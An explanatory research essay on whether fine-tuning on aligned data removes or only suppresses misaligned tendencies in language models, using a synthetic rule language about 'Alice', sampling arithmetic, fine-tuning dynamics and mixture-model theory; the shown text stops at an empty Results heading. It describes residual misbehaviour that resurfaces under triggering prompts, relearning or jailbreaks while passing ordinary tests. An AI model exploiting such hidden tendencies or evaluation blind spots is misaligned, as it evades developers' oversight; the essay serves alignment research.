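# Does fine-tuning on aligned data remove misaligned tendencies or only suppress them?

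## The question, and two ways to measure a tendency

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, good and bad, then correct it with further training, often only on examples of good behaviour. The further training may remove the bad tendencies the model picked up earlier, or it may leave them in place and only make them rare in the situations people usually check. Both outcomes can produce the same results on an ordinary test, so the conclusion depends heavily on what one measures.

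### How a model learns good and bad patterns together

A model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: the probability that this token comes next. Together these numbers form the conditional next-token distribution, "conditional" because it depends on the text so far. To write, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out:

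$$\pi(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\pi(y_l \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the *y*'s are the tokens that follow it, and each factor is one next-token probability.

Pretraining sets these probabilities. At each position in a real text, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the loss smaller. The procedure is the same whether or not people approve of the text. If an opening continues correctly 60% of the time in the training text and wrongly 40% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model predicts those same percentages. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that internet text contains falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code, and that a pretrained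 model imitates those along with the rest.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect a much smaller set of prompts with responses they like, and train the model to predict those responses. If every response follows the rules the model should keep, the model is being fine-tuned on aligned data alone. This data contains no examples marked as wrong, so a bad continuation becomes less likely only because a good one becomes more likely. Training acts directly only on the contexts that the data covers. Behavior in other contexts changes because the model uses the same weights there.

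Korbak and colleagues described the usual sequence as "learning and then unlearning" undesirable behaviour, but it is far from obvious that "unlearning" is the right word. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) instead propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the other characters could remain in the model. There is also direct evidence that differences created by pretraining can persist through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that had different pretraining text about AI but identical post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining text.

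### A rule about Alice

An artificial example makes the question exact. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, built a small language whose sentences describe a person: a name, a home, a pet, a job and so on, in any order. On top of the grammar they placed a handful of if-then rules. One of them is that a person named Alice must be a builder. A sentence that obeys every rule that applies to it counts as aligned, and a grammatical sentence that breaks one counts as misaligned. (The words mean nothing more than that in this setting. A sentence about Alice that never mentions a job breaks no rule, and a rule of higher priority can overrule this one, a complication to set aside for now.)

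Now suppose we pretrain a model on sentences that sometimes break the rule, so that Alice is often a builder but sometimes a doctor, and then fine-tune it on sentences that never break it. Does the model still have a tendency to give Alice the wrong job?

One way to measure the tendency is free sampling, in which the model writes a few hundred sentences from its own distribution and we count how many break the rule. The other is to give it the text "This person is named Alice and works as a" and read the next-token probabilities directly. If "builder" has 70% and the other jobs share 30%, the failure probability in that context is 30%, and measuring it takes only one run of the model. Bruijns and colleagues call such a text an elicitation prompt. It meets the rule's condition and stops just before the token that the rule governs.

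### Why the two measurements can disagree

A simple sum connects them. Let *c* stand for any context that triggers the rule, *P(c)* for how often free sampling arrives at that context, and *f(c)* for the probability of a wrong token once there. The failure rate in free samples is

$$R=\sum_{c} P(c)\,f(c)$$

Free sampling estimates *R*, while an elicitation prompt gives *f(c)* for one context. The same weighting appears in the theory of fine-tuning. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) define a model's alignment score as the average probability of an aligned completion. They show that a small change in a next-token distribution moves the score in proportion to the probability of reaching that point in the text, so the model's behavior at points it seldom reaches hardly affects the score.

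Suppose fine-tuning has fixed the Alice rule everywhere except in one kind of context, say sentences where her name comes after a certain pet and a certain sport. Free sampling arrives there once in 1,000 sentences, and the model then gets the job wrong 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. The chance that *n* samples contain at least one failure is

$$1-(1-R)^n$$

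which is the equal-probability case of a formula for deployment risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025). For 500 samples it comes to about 14%. Six testers out of seven would see a perfect record. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, a tester would need about 10,000 sentences.

A tester who sees zero failures in 500 samples can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.6%, because at that rate all 500 samples would be clean one time in twenty. That bound is twenty times the true rate in the example. It also places no limit on the failure rate in the bad context, because even if the model got Alice's job wrong there every time, the overall rate would be just 0.1%. A tester can learn almost nothing about much rarer failures from sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs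 in Language Models*, note that when the probability of a behaviour is well below 1/*n*, the average over *n* samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish one chance in ten billion from one in a hundred billion billion.

A failure this rare sometimes matters little, and a model that fails in 0.03% of sentences is certainly better than one that fails in 40%. But *P(c)* is not fixed. In free sampling, it depends on how often the model itself produces the context, which fine-tuning can change. A model that stopped writing about Alice would show no failures in sampling, even if *f(c)* were unchanged. In real use, people write the prompts. If their prompts put the model in the bad context one time in ten, the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3% without any change in the model. Wu and Hilton point out that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, can be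 very rare in training but become common once somebody is looking for them.

The number of queries also matters. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that fails in 0.03% of sentences produces about 300 failures per million sentences. Dorman and colleagues describe post-training as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution, where a developer's tests are unlikely to detect them but a large user base will encounter them.

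Sampling settings can hide a tendency too. At temperature 0, a common setting, the program always takes the most probable token. With "builder" at 70%, Alice would be a builder in every sample from that prompt, and the other 30% would never show up.

Direct reading also has weaknesses. It depends on finding the right prompt, so a tester who never tries the odd combination of pet and sport will miss the problem. Outside a toy language, one token is also rarely enough to measure the tendency, since a harmful answer can take countless forms. Jones and colleagues compare the options for large models. Computing the probability of one specific harmful answer takes a single run, but that probability may be a poor guide to how likely the model is to produce something harmful in other words. Sampling repeatedly from the same prompt gives a better estimate of how often the model answers harmfully,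 but takes much more computation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) keeps the two measurements separate for this reason. It reports how much more probable a fixed bad response is than a fixed good one, separately uses a judge model to grade freely generated answers, and warns that the first measurement does not directly estimate the second. A bad response can become more probable relative to a good one while both stay so improbable that the model never writes either. For large models, the practical counterpart of an elicitation prompt is therefore usually a triggering prompt with many sampled answers, which estimates *f(c)* for that prompt and leaves out *P(c)*.

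### Four tests of removal

Suppression means that a behaviour has become rarer in ordinary use, but some context, further training or change inside the network still brings it out readily. Removal means that the behaviour is absent even in triggering contexts, and returns no more readily than it would arise in a comparable model that never had it. The comparison model is necessary because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so "absent" cannot mean zero probability. For the Alice rule, the natural comparison is a model of the same design pretrained on the same language without the rule-breaking sentences.

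Four tests, in rising order of strictness, separate the possibilities:

1. **Free samples.** When the model writes freely, Alice has the wrong job no more often than in the comparison model's sentences.
2. **Triggering contexts.** After prompts that name Alice and ask for her job, including prompts unlike any in the fine-tuning data, the wrong jobs get no more probability than in the comparison model.
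3. **Relearning.** When someone trains the model on rule-breaking sentences again, the failure comes back no faster than the comparison model acquires it.
4. **Internal mechanism.** No part of the network can still produce the wrong job if a small internal change lets it through.

These are degrees, and a model can pass one test and fail the next. The arithmetic above shows how a model can produce clean free samples and still fail in triggering contexts. Bruijns and colleagues observed this in their synthetic language. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found large models that looked clean on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training data.

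*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that a model's outputs and its relearning speed can give different results. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token distributions on text in both languages, until the two matched almost perfectly. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its ability in Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the converted model learned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A freshly initialised network that had learned to copy the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, so the converted model's faster learning must have come from its old weights.

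Quick relearning proves little without such a comparison. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld from chess models the training signal for answering a check. Once they restored it, the best of these models reached a set level of skill with under 1% of the data that training from scratch would have taken, not counting a short warm-up. They had learned most of what they needed from the rest of chess. Even so, they needed 5 to 20 times more data than models that had once had the skill and then lost it, starting from the same level of performance. So a model without any history of a behaviour can acquire it fast, and a model with a history can be faster still. (Both experiments concern abilities. A bad tendency is more a matter of which ability the model uses when, and it might respond differently.)

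Whether a suppressed behaviour returns also depends on the kind of further training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit suppressed a secret that a model had memorised. Fifty steps of training on unrelated text did not bring it back, but one step on the secret itself did. He, Jiang and colleagues accordingly score durability separately from immediate success in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), and report that SFT often does worse on durability.

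For the internal test, researchers intervene in the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) took image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten a class of pictures, inserted the original network's internal features for that class partway through, and ran the remaining layers. If the forgotten class reappears in the output, the later layers can still use those features, and the paper counts the class as suppressed. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) used a smaller intervention. It trained small networks to stop reporting one attribute of their input, and restoring the old bias, a constant added at the output, made some of them detect the attribute again.

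This test is easy to set too strictly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) could still detect the suppressed secret perfectly, which is consistent with the secret's return after one step of training. But information that a probe can read does not always produce bad behaviour. A model that never makes Alice a doctor still has to represent doctors, because Bob may be one. A surviving route from Alice's name to the wrong job would be evidence against removal. A relearning test could miss such a route if it depends on a cue that is absent from the relearning data. Researchers who look for a route inside the network and find none may have looked in the wrong layer or used the wrong tool.

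## What the mathematics of fine-tuning predicts

SFT lowers the probability of the wrong token in contexts that the aligned data contains, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Its effect in other contexts depends on how far the network generalises, which no formula gives in advance. Theorists have tried to predict this effect in two ways. One is to follow the effect of each training step, and the other is to treat a model as a blend of well-behaved and ill-behaved parts.

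### One step on one sentence

At each position in a text, the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A function named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The SFT loss for a response *y* to a prompt *x* adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the response's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{l}\log \pi(y_l\mid x,\,y_{<l})$$

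where $y_{<l}$ is the part of the response before token *l*. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, build their analysis on the slope of this loss with respect to each score, which is the model's probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i-t_i$$

The target $t_i$ is 1 for the token in the training text at that position and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score against its slope, so the right token's score goes up by the step size times 1 − π, and each wrong token's score goes down by the step size times its probability.

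Suppose that a pretrained model has reached "This person is named Alice and works as a", and that only three jobs have any noticeable probability. The training sentence makes Alice a builder. If training could adjust the scores directly, with a step size of 1 (much larger than a real one, so that the change is visible), the numbers would move like this:

| Job | Before | Change in score | After one step | After two steps |
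|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Doctor | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Teacher | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

After one step the wrong jobs have lost more than a third of their probability.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) notes that the push on the right token has strength 1 − π, so it weakens as that token becomes more likely. In the example, it takes about 65 steps to bring the probability of the wrong jobs below 1%, and about ten times as many to bring it below 0.1%. No finite number of steps brings it to zero, because the softmax gives every token with a finite score a nonzero probability.

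### Contexts that the data lacks

Real training adjusts the shared weights, so a step on one sentence changes the scores elsewhere too. Ren and Sutherland split the effect into three factors. If the model takes one step on a training context $x_u$, its log probabilities in another context $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)= -\eta\;A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;G(x_u)+O(\eta^2)$$

*G* is the slope from above, the probability minus the target in the training context. *K*, the kernel, measures how strongly a weight change that moves the scores in $x_u$ also moves them in $x_o$. *A* converts the changes in scores into changes in log probabilities, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. η is the step size, and the last term covers effects that are negligible for small steps.

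Whether the correction spreads depends on *K*. Suppose a second Alice context, absent from the data, has the same starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every score there moves by a fixed fraction *k* of its movement in the training context. When training has reduced the combined probability of the wrong jobs to 1% in the training context, it is also 1% in the unseen context if *k* is 1, about 9% if *k* is 0.5, and about 39% if *k* is 0.1. Training on the same sentence for ten times as many steps would lower the 39% only to about 33%, because the updates to both contexts shrink as training continues.

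This toy calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because real data contains many contexts, and a small *k* from each could add up to a large change. But it does show that the uncertainty lies in how the network computes Alice's job. If the network uses one internal signal for her name wherever it appears, then *k* is high across all Alice sentences and a few examples might fix the rule everywhere. If it handles some combinations of pet and sport separately, the correction may never reach them. Generalisation can also go too far. In Ren and Sutherland's demonstration with handwritten digits, training on pictures of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike.

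### When the bad response gets likelier too

One experiment seems to contradict the arithmetic of the Alice table. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of assistant responses. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model with 350 million weights, on only the preferred responses. The log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the preferred ones.

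Hong and colleagues attributed the rise in the probability of rejected responses to the loss, which has no term penalizing tokens outside the training text, and argued for adding one. That explanation is incomplete, because the softmax does push down every competing token at the positions the data covers. But a rejected response diverges from the preferred one at some point, and every token after that follows text that the training data does not contain. Suppose a rejected response has 50 tokens, and training lowers the probability of the token where it diverges from 0.3 to 0.1. This lowers the response's log probability by 1.10. If the model has also become better at dialogue in general and gives each of the other 49 tokens 3% more probability than before, those tokens add 1.45. The response as a whole is then more probable, although the model is less likely to choose the token where it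 diverges.

The pilot used one small model, and "rejected" only means that a person preferred the other response. Many rejected responses are reasonable. Much of the rise may just reflect a pretrained model learning how assistants talk. Hong and colleagues give this as one explanation.

Ren and Sutherland followed the same quantity for longer and in larger models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned on 5,000 preferred responses for several epochs (passes through the data) and checked 500 of the prompts after every 25 updates. The rejected responses became slightly more probable at the start, as in the pilot, and then gradually less probable. Learning the preferred responses raises the probability of the rejected ones through the kernel, because the two are similar, but it also lowers it, because probabilities must sum to one. The first effect weakens as the model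 learns the training data, and eventually the second outweighs it. Random strings of words, which resemble nothing in the data, became less probable from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions kept becoming more probable even where they did not fit the question, because the model was learning those answers directly.

So the rise in the pilot looks like an early phase that longer training can reverse. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), connects this phase with the complaint that SFT alone is not enough for alignment, since training at first makes a wide range of similar responses more likely, aligned or not. A short run may end before the bad response becomes less likely. The main measurements also used prompts from the training set, so they show the bad response becoming less likely on questions the data covered, but mostly don't show whether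 the same happens on other questions.

### The alignment-dynamics theorem

Huang and colleagues combine this step-by-step analysis with their alignment score *S*, the average probability of an aligned completion. For one small step of SFT, their theorem gives the expected change in the score as

$$\Delta S=\eta\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{m}\sum_{y_{<m}}\;\pi(y_{<m}\mid x)\;\cdot\;a(1-a)\;\cdot\;\left(F_{\text{drive}}+F_{\text{rebound}}\right)+O(\eta^2)$$

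The sums run over every position *m* and every text $y_{<m}$ that the model could have written before it, and the average 𝔼 is over test prompts and training examples. Here *a* is the probability that the model's completion will be aligned, given that it starts with $y_{<m}$.

**Prefix probability.** The factor $\pi(y_{<m}\mid x)$ is the probability that the model begins its response with the prefix $y_{<m}$. Because of this factor, text that the model seldom produces hardly affects the score. Perfectly repairing the rare context from earlier, which free sampling reaches once in 1,000 sentences, raises the score by 0.0003. In a context that the model reaches half the time, a repair of one percentage point raises the score by 0.005, about 17 times as much. The average over prompts also gives little weight to questions that people seldom ask.

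The gate applies only to the score, so the formula does not imply that training leaves the probabilities in rare contexts unchanged. The score would barely change whether or not training altered them. How those probabilities change depends on the kernel and the data. SFT trains on the texts in its dataset rather than on samples from the model, so a context can be common in the data but rare in the model's writing, or the reverse.

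Alignment has been found to change mostly the first few tokens of a response. Huang and colleagues also connect this finding with the gate, since a short prefix is more probable than a long one. That can only be part of the explanation, because the probabilities of all possible prefixes sum to 1 at every position. Late positions therefore have the same total weight as early ones, spread over many more texts.

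The uncertainty factor, *a*(1 − *a*), is largest, at 0.25, when both outcomes are equally likely. At *a* = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The same shift in the scores therefore changes a probability much less when it is already close to 0 or 1. This may also help explain why early tokens matter, because a response that begins with a refusal will usually remain one.

**Driving force.** This is the influence of the training data. Let $\pi^+$ be the model's next-token distribution among completions that will turn out aligned, $\pi^-$ the distribution among those that will not, and *p* the distribution in the data. In the simplest case, with one token to predict and a kernel that moves each score only by its own slope,

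$$F_{\text{drive}}=\sum_i(\pi^+_i-\pi^-_i)\,p_i$$

It is positive when the data resembles the model's aligned completions more than its misaligned ones. In the full theorem, the two distributions are compared through the kernel, so similar tokens and contexts count, not just identical ones.

**Rebound force.** This term depends only on the model's current state, and in the same simple case it is

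$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-a\sum_i(\pi^+_i)^2+(1-a)\sum_i(\pi^-_i)^2$$

The sums of squares measure how much the model concentrates on a few tokens. When aligned completions dominate, the term's negative part usually outweighs its positive part, so the term works against further alignment.

We can check this with the three-job example. The aligned outcome is "builder", so *a* is 0.5, $\pi^+$ puts all its probability on "builder", and $\pi^-$ splits 0.6 to 0.4 between "doctor" and "teacher". The driving force is 1, and the rebound force is −0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 + 0.16) = −0.24. Multiplying their sum, 0.76, by the uncertainty factor of 0.25 gives a predicted rise of 0.19. The actual rise in the table was 0.18, and the difference comes from the oversized step. Once "builder" has reached 0.99, the driving force is still 1, but the rebound force is about −0.985 and the uncertainty factor is 0.0099, so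 the score rises more than 1,000 times more slowly.

If the developer then moves on to data with no bearing on the behaviour, the driving force is close to zero and the rebound force remains, so the score should tend to fall. (Huang and colleagues ran experiments on this, which belong with the other tests of further training.)

The formula depends on the model only through its current probabilities and current kernel, so a rebound does not require any memory of the pretrained model. A model that never had the bad tendency would show the same rebound if it matched on both. A fall in the score after unrelated training is therefore weak evidence of a stored tendency unless a comparison model's score falls less.

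A model's training history can still affect how it responds to further training, through details that the alignment score doesn't measure. For example, two models might both make Alice a builder 90% of the time, but one makes her a doctor 9% of the time and a teacher 1%, while the other makes her each 5% of the time. Their alignment scores are identical. If both are then trained on sentences in which Alice is a doctor, the theorem implies that the alignment score of the model with 9% on "doctor" starts to fall about 27% faster. Huang and colleagues call this a posterior imprint, and it gives a precise sense in which a corrected model could remain easier to corrupt. The other way history can matter is through the kernel, which depends on the weights. That would fit the bilingual model's fast relearning of Korean.

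These predictions rest on an assumption that Huang and colleagues take from Ren and Sutherland: during fine-tuning, the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable, so training changes the model's answers without much changing which contexts it treats as similar. Ren and Sutherland found this reasonable in their own experiments. Huang and colleagues restrict the theory to SFT with limited data, say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale, and note that the assumption fails for pretraining. They also suspect that durable alignment would require leaving the conditions the theory describes. The theory is therefore least reliable where removal would be most likely, because a network that learned the rule properly, by coming to represent "Alice" in a new way during fine-tuning, would also change which contexts it treats as similar.

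### A model as a blend

The mixture account leaves out the training steps and starts from the finished model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability that a model gives to a text *s* as a weighted sum:

$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of $P_-$ before the model reads a prompt. One can think of the components as the distributions of different sources in the pretraining text, some polite and some not. In this picture, fine-tuning on aligned data reduces α.

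A prompt changes the weights. The model's continuation depends on which component is the likelier source of the text so far, and Bayes' rule gives the new weight of the bad component:

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha\,P_-(\text{prompt})}{\alpha\,P_-(\text{prompt})+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(\text{prompt})}$$

Suppose fine-tuning cuts the weight from 0.4 to 0.01. A tester who samples freely sees the bad component in about 1% of texts where it used to be 40%, a large and real improvement. Now a prompt contains a cue that is 100 times likelier under the bad component than under the good one. The odds of the bad component were 1 to 99. Multiplied by 100 they are 100 to 99, and the weight is back to about 0.5. Cues of other strengths give the following weights:

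| How many times likelier the cue is under the bad component | Bad weight if it starts at 0.4 | Bad weight if it starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning helps in every row, but much less where the cue is strong. Any ordinary feature of a text could act as a strong cue, even without an attacker, if it mostly accompanied bad behaviour in the pretraining data.

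Wolf and colleagues score every sentence for some behaviour between −1 and +1. They assume that the model's bad component scores below some negative level on average, whatever the prompt, and that it stays distinguishable from the good component by at least a fixed amount per sentence, however long the text gets. They prove that if the bad component has any weight α above zero in the model, however small, some prompt brings the whole model's average score down to about that negative level. The prompt length sufficient to do this grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so each tenfold cut in α adds the same amount of text. They conclude that an alignment method that weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts.

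Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a related account of abilities in 2024. They suggested that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A model may then seem to have forgotten an older ability when it has only become less likely to infer that a prompt calls for it. Huang and colleagues group this with accounts of "distributional reweighting". The arithmetic is the same as for the mixture, with tasks replacing the good and bad components.

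Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes such weights more readily than it changes what lies beneath them. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, probed models with texts that varied one property at a time. Most of the change in probability came from shifts in which topics and styles the model expected, and only a small fraction came from new factual knowledge. The shifts in topic and style happened quickly, used little of the network's capacity and appeared mainly at the beginning of a text, while facts took much longer to learn. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning mainly changed the weights. But a rule such as "Alice is a builder" may have more in common with a fact than with a style, and these results do not settle whether SFT would handle it like a fact or like a style.

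### How far the mixture argument reaches

Almost any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways, so writing a model as one does not in itself reveal anything about its internals. The theory also assumes that one component stays bad after every prompt and stays distinct from the other, which might be false of a given network. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so in their experiments with the Llama family they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins, and found behaviour that matched the theory. From these they estimated α for behaviours such as agreeableness at less than one in 60 million, far too rare for ordinary sampling tests to detect. They also found that the bad component seemed about five times more distinguishable in a model trained with human feedback than in the raw pretrained one. They conjecture that such training makes bad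 behaviour both rarer and easier to single out, but they leave the question open, and it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, not SFT alone.

The theorem also guarantees only that such a prompt exists. It does not estimate how often people will write one, so it cannot give the failure rate of a deployed model. It does not distinguish suppression from removal either, because it does not compare the fine-tuned model with one pretrained only on rule-abiding sentences, which might also have some prompt that leads it to give Alice the wrong job.

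My main doubt would be about the step from "fine-tuning lowers the bad weight" to "fine-tuning does nothing else".

Gradient descent can lower the loss on sentences about Alice in more than one way. It can reduce the weight of a rule-breaking component without changing the component itself, in which case a strong cue makes the network predict the wrong jobs again. It can also change what the network predicts for Alice under every component, so that the cue still raises the component's weight but the component no longer breaks the rule. The two solutions can give identical probabilities and an identical loss on the fine-tuning sentences, and differ only in contexts that the data lacks. The network's predictions in those contexts depend on its kernel, which varies between networks and which researchers have to measure.

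## A controlled experiment in a synthetic language

To measure how far a correction spreads beyond the fine-tuning data, researchers need to know exactly what the training data contained and which answers count as wrong. Nobody knows either very precisely for a model trained on internet text. Bruijns and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all of their training data from the small artificial language that the Alice rule comes from. They pretrained 40 small models on a mixture of rule-abiding and rule-breaking sentences, then fine-tuned them on rule-abiding sentences only. They measured the remaining failures using both free sampling and elicitation prompts.

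### The language and its rules

Invented biographies are a common tool for studying what language models learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated profiles of 100,000 fictional people to study how models store and retrieve facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted the profiles in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) and tested each model on wordings kept out of its training data. A model that passes this test must have learned the fact, because it cannot have memorised the sentence.

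Bruijns and colleagues kept the profile format but replaced facts about individuals with rules about combinations. "Alice" has no fixed biography. It is one of four names that a sentence may contain, and only the rules restrict what can appear with it.

Every sentence starts with "This person" and then describes five of nine features, such as name, job, pet and location, in any order. Each feature has four possible values and two interchangeable lead-in phrases. For example, a name can follow "is named" or "is called". Each lead-in and each value is a single token, so ten tokens follow "This person", alternating between lead-ins and values.

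This small grammar allows about 495 million sentences, because there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 ways to pick five features in order and 8 ways to express each one. The models trained on only 1,200 of these sentences, so almost any sentence a tester might try is new to them.

Five rules apply on top of the grammar:

| If the sentence has | it must also have | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Alice | Job: builder | 10 |
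| Sport: tennis | Location: Sydney | 5 |
| Pet: rat | Music: rock | 7 |
| Music: pop | Location: Chicago | 15 |
| Pet: crane | Job: doctor | 18 |

A rule matters only when the sentence mentions the feature it restricts. There are two pairs of rules that can conflict with each other. If Alice has a pet crane, one rule makes her a builder and another makes her a doctor, and the crane rule takes precedence because it has higher priority. Similarly, a tennis player who listens to pop lives in Chicago because the rule that requires Chicago has higher priority.

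Bruijns and colleagues sort the grammatical sentences into three classes. Neutral sentences trigger no rule. Explicitly aligned sentences trigger at least one and satisfy every rule they trigger, after any clash has gone to the higher priority. Misaligned sentences break a rule that applies to them. Some examples, with only the values written out:

| Values in the sentence | Deciding rule | Class |
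|---|---|---|
| Charlie, tea, Paris, lizard, French | none | neutral |
| Alice, builder, tea, Paris, French | Alice → builder | explicitly aligned |
| Alice, doctor, tea, Paris, French | Alice → builder | misaligned |
| Alice, doctor, crane, tea, Paris | crane → doctor | explicitly aligned |
| Alice, builder, crane, tea, Paris | crane → doctor | misaligned |

These labels refer only to the rules. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a similar choice in their own synthetic data set, where each task has two coherent answers and they simply designate one as aligned. The rules let a short program grade every sentence without error, so no judge model is needed. The drawback is that the rules are unrelated. Learning that Alice is a builder doesn't help a model predict where tennis players live, whereas real bad behaviours may have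 a common basis, so that correcting one also affects the others.

### Two training orders with the same total

The training set contained 400 neutral, 400 explicitly aligned and 400 misaligned sentences. Each epoch used 1,200 sentences from these pools, in proportions that the experimenters set. Pretraining lasted 800 epochs.

Under the balanced curriculum, 40% of the sentences were misaligned throughout. Under the imbalanced curriculum, the share stayed at 5% at first and then rose linearly to 80%. Bruijns and colleagues chose the final share so that the average over all of pretraining was again 40%. If it was exactly 80%, the initial period would have lasted about 53 epochs. Neutral and explicitly aligned sentences made up the rest in equal parts. Halfway through pretraining, a model on the imbalanced curriculum had trained on about half as many misaligned examples as one on the balanced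 curriculum. By the end, the average misaligned sentence had appeared about 960 times under either curriculum.

Fine-tuning then ran for 200 epochs on equal parts neutral and explicitly aligned sentences. It used the same format and the same pools of sentences as pretraining, so the only change was that the misaligned sentences were gone. Real fine-tuning usually also changes the kind of text, for instance from web pages to conversations, and is usually a far smaller part of training than the fifth of all epochs it took up here. That should give the correction a better chance than it would have in practice.

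Each model was a four-layer transformer, the standard network design for language models, with roughly 800,000 weights. Bruijns and colleagues trained 20 models per curriculum, each from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Each run took just under three minutes on one graphics processor.

### How the two measurements work here

For free sampling, each model wrote 500 sentences. A program then checked whether each sentence was grammatical and, if so, whether it broke a rule. P(Misaligned) is the share of grammatical sentences that broke a rule. Without the grammar check, a damaged model that wrote nonsense might seem to have improved, because its sentences would not break any rules about jobs.

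For the other measurement, Bruijns and colleagues generated 250 elicitation prompts, 50 for each rule. Each prompt triggers exactly one rule and ends with the lead-in for the feature that the rule restricts. Here is one that fits this description for the Alice rule:

> This person drinks tea, is named Alice, lives in Paris and works as a

There is no crane to overrule the Alice rule and nothing that triggers another rule. Suppose the model gives 0.79 to "builder" and 0.09, 0.07 and 0.04 to the other three jobs, with the last 0.01 on tokens that would be ungrammatical there. Then

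$$P(\text{Misaligned})=\frac{0.09+0.07+0.04}{0.79+0.09+0.07+0.04}\approx 0.20$$

(These numbers only illustrate the method.) Averaging over the prompts gives the model's score.

The Alice rule is tested with fifty different prompts. Only four can be as short as "This person is named Alice and works as a", because there are two lead-ins for the name and two for the job. Most of the prompts must therefore include other features, so the set tests whether the rule holds when Alice appears alongside different features. Bruijns and colleagues also removed from the training set every sentence that contained a prompt, so a model cannot answer by completing a sentence it has memorised. Zucchet and colleagues took the same precaution with their withheld wordings.

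Reading a single token also avoids the problem that complicated the ORPO pilot, because it covers only the point where a good and a bad sentence diverge. It takes less compute too, since the 250 prompts need 250 runs of the model and 500 free sentences need about 5,000. Each run on a prompt gives a probability rather than just a yes or no.

The two scores are on different scales, because most sentences don't contain both a rule's condition and the feature it restricts. A model that had learned the grammar but none of the rules, and picked features and values evenly, would break a rule in only about 24% of its free sentences but get Alice's job wrong 75% of the time. A score of 0.2 would therefore be only slightly better than this model's on free samples, but much better on elicitation prompts. Zucchet and colleagues use a similar baseline, a model that knows how common each value is overall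 but nothing about any particular person.

Each elicitation prompt triggers only one rule, so the prompts do not test what a model does when rules clash, such as whether it knows that Alice with a crane should be a doctor. They also test each rule in only one direction. Features can come in any order, so a sentence may make someone a doctor before naming them, and the model should then avoid "Alice". This kind of failure counts in the free samples, but no elicitation prompt tests for it.

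### Results

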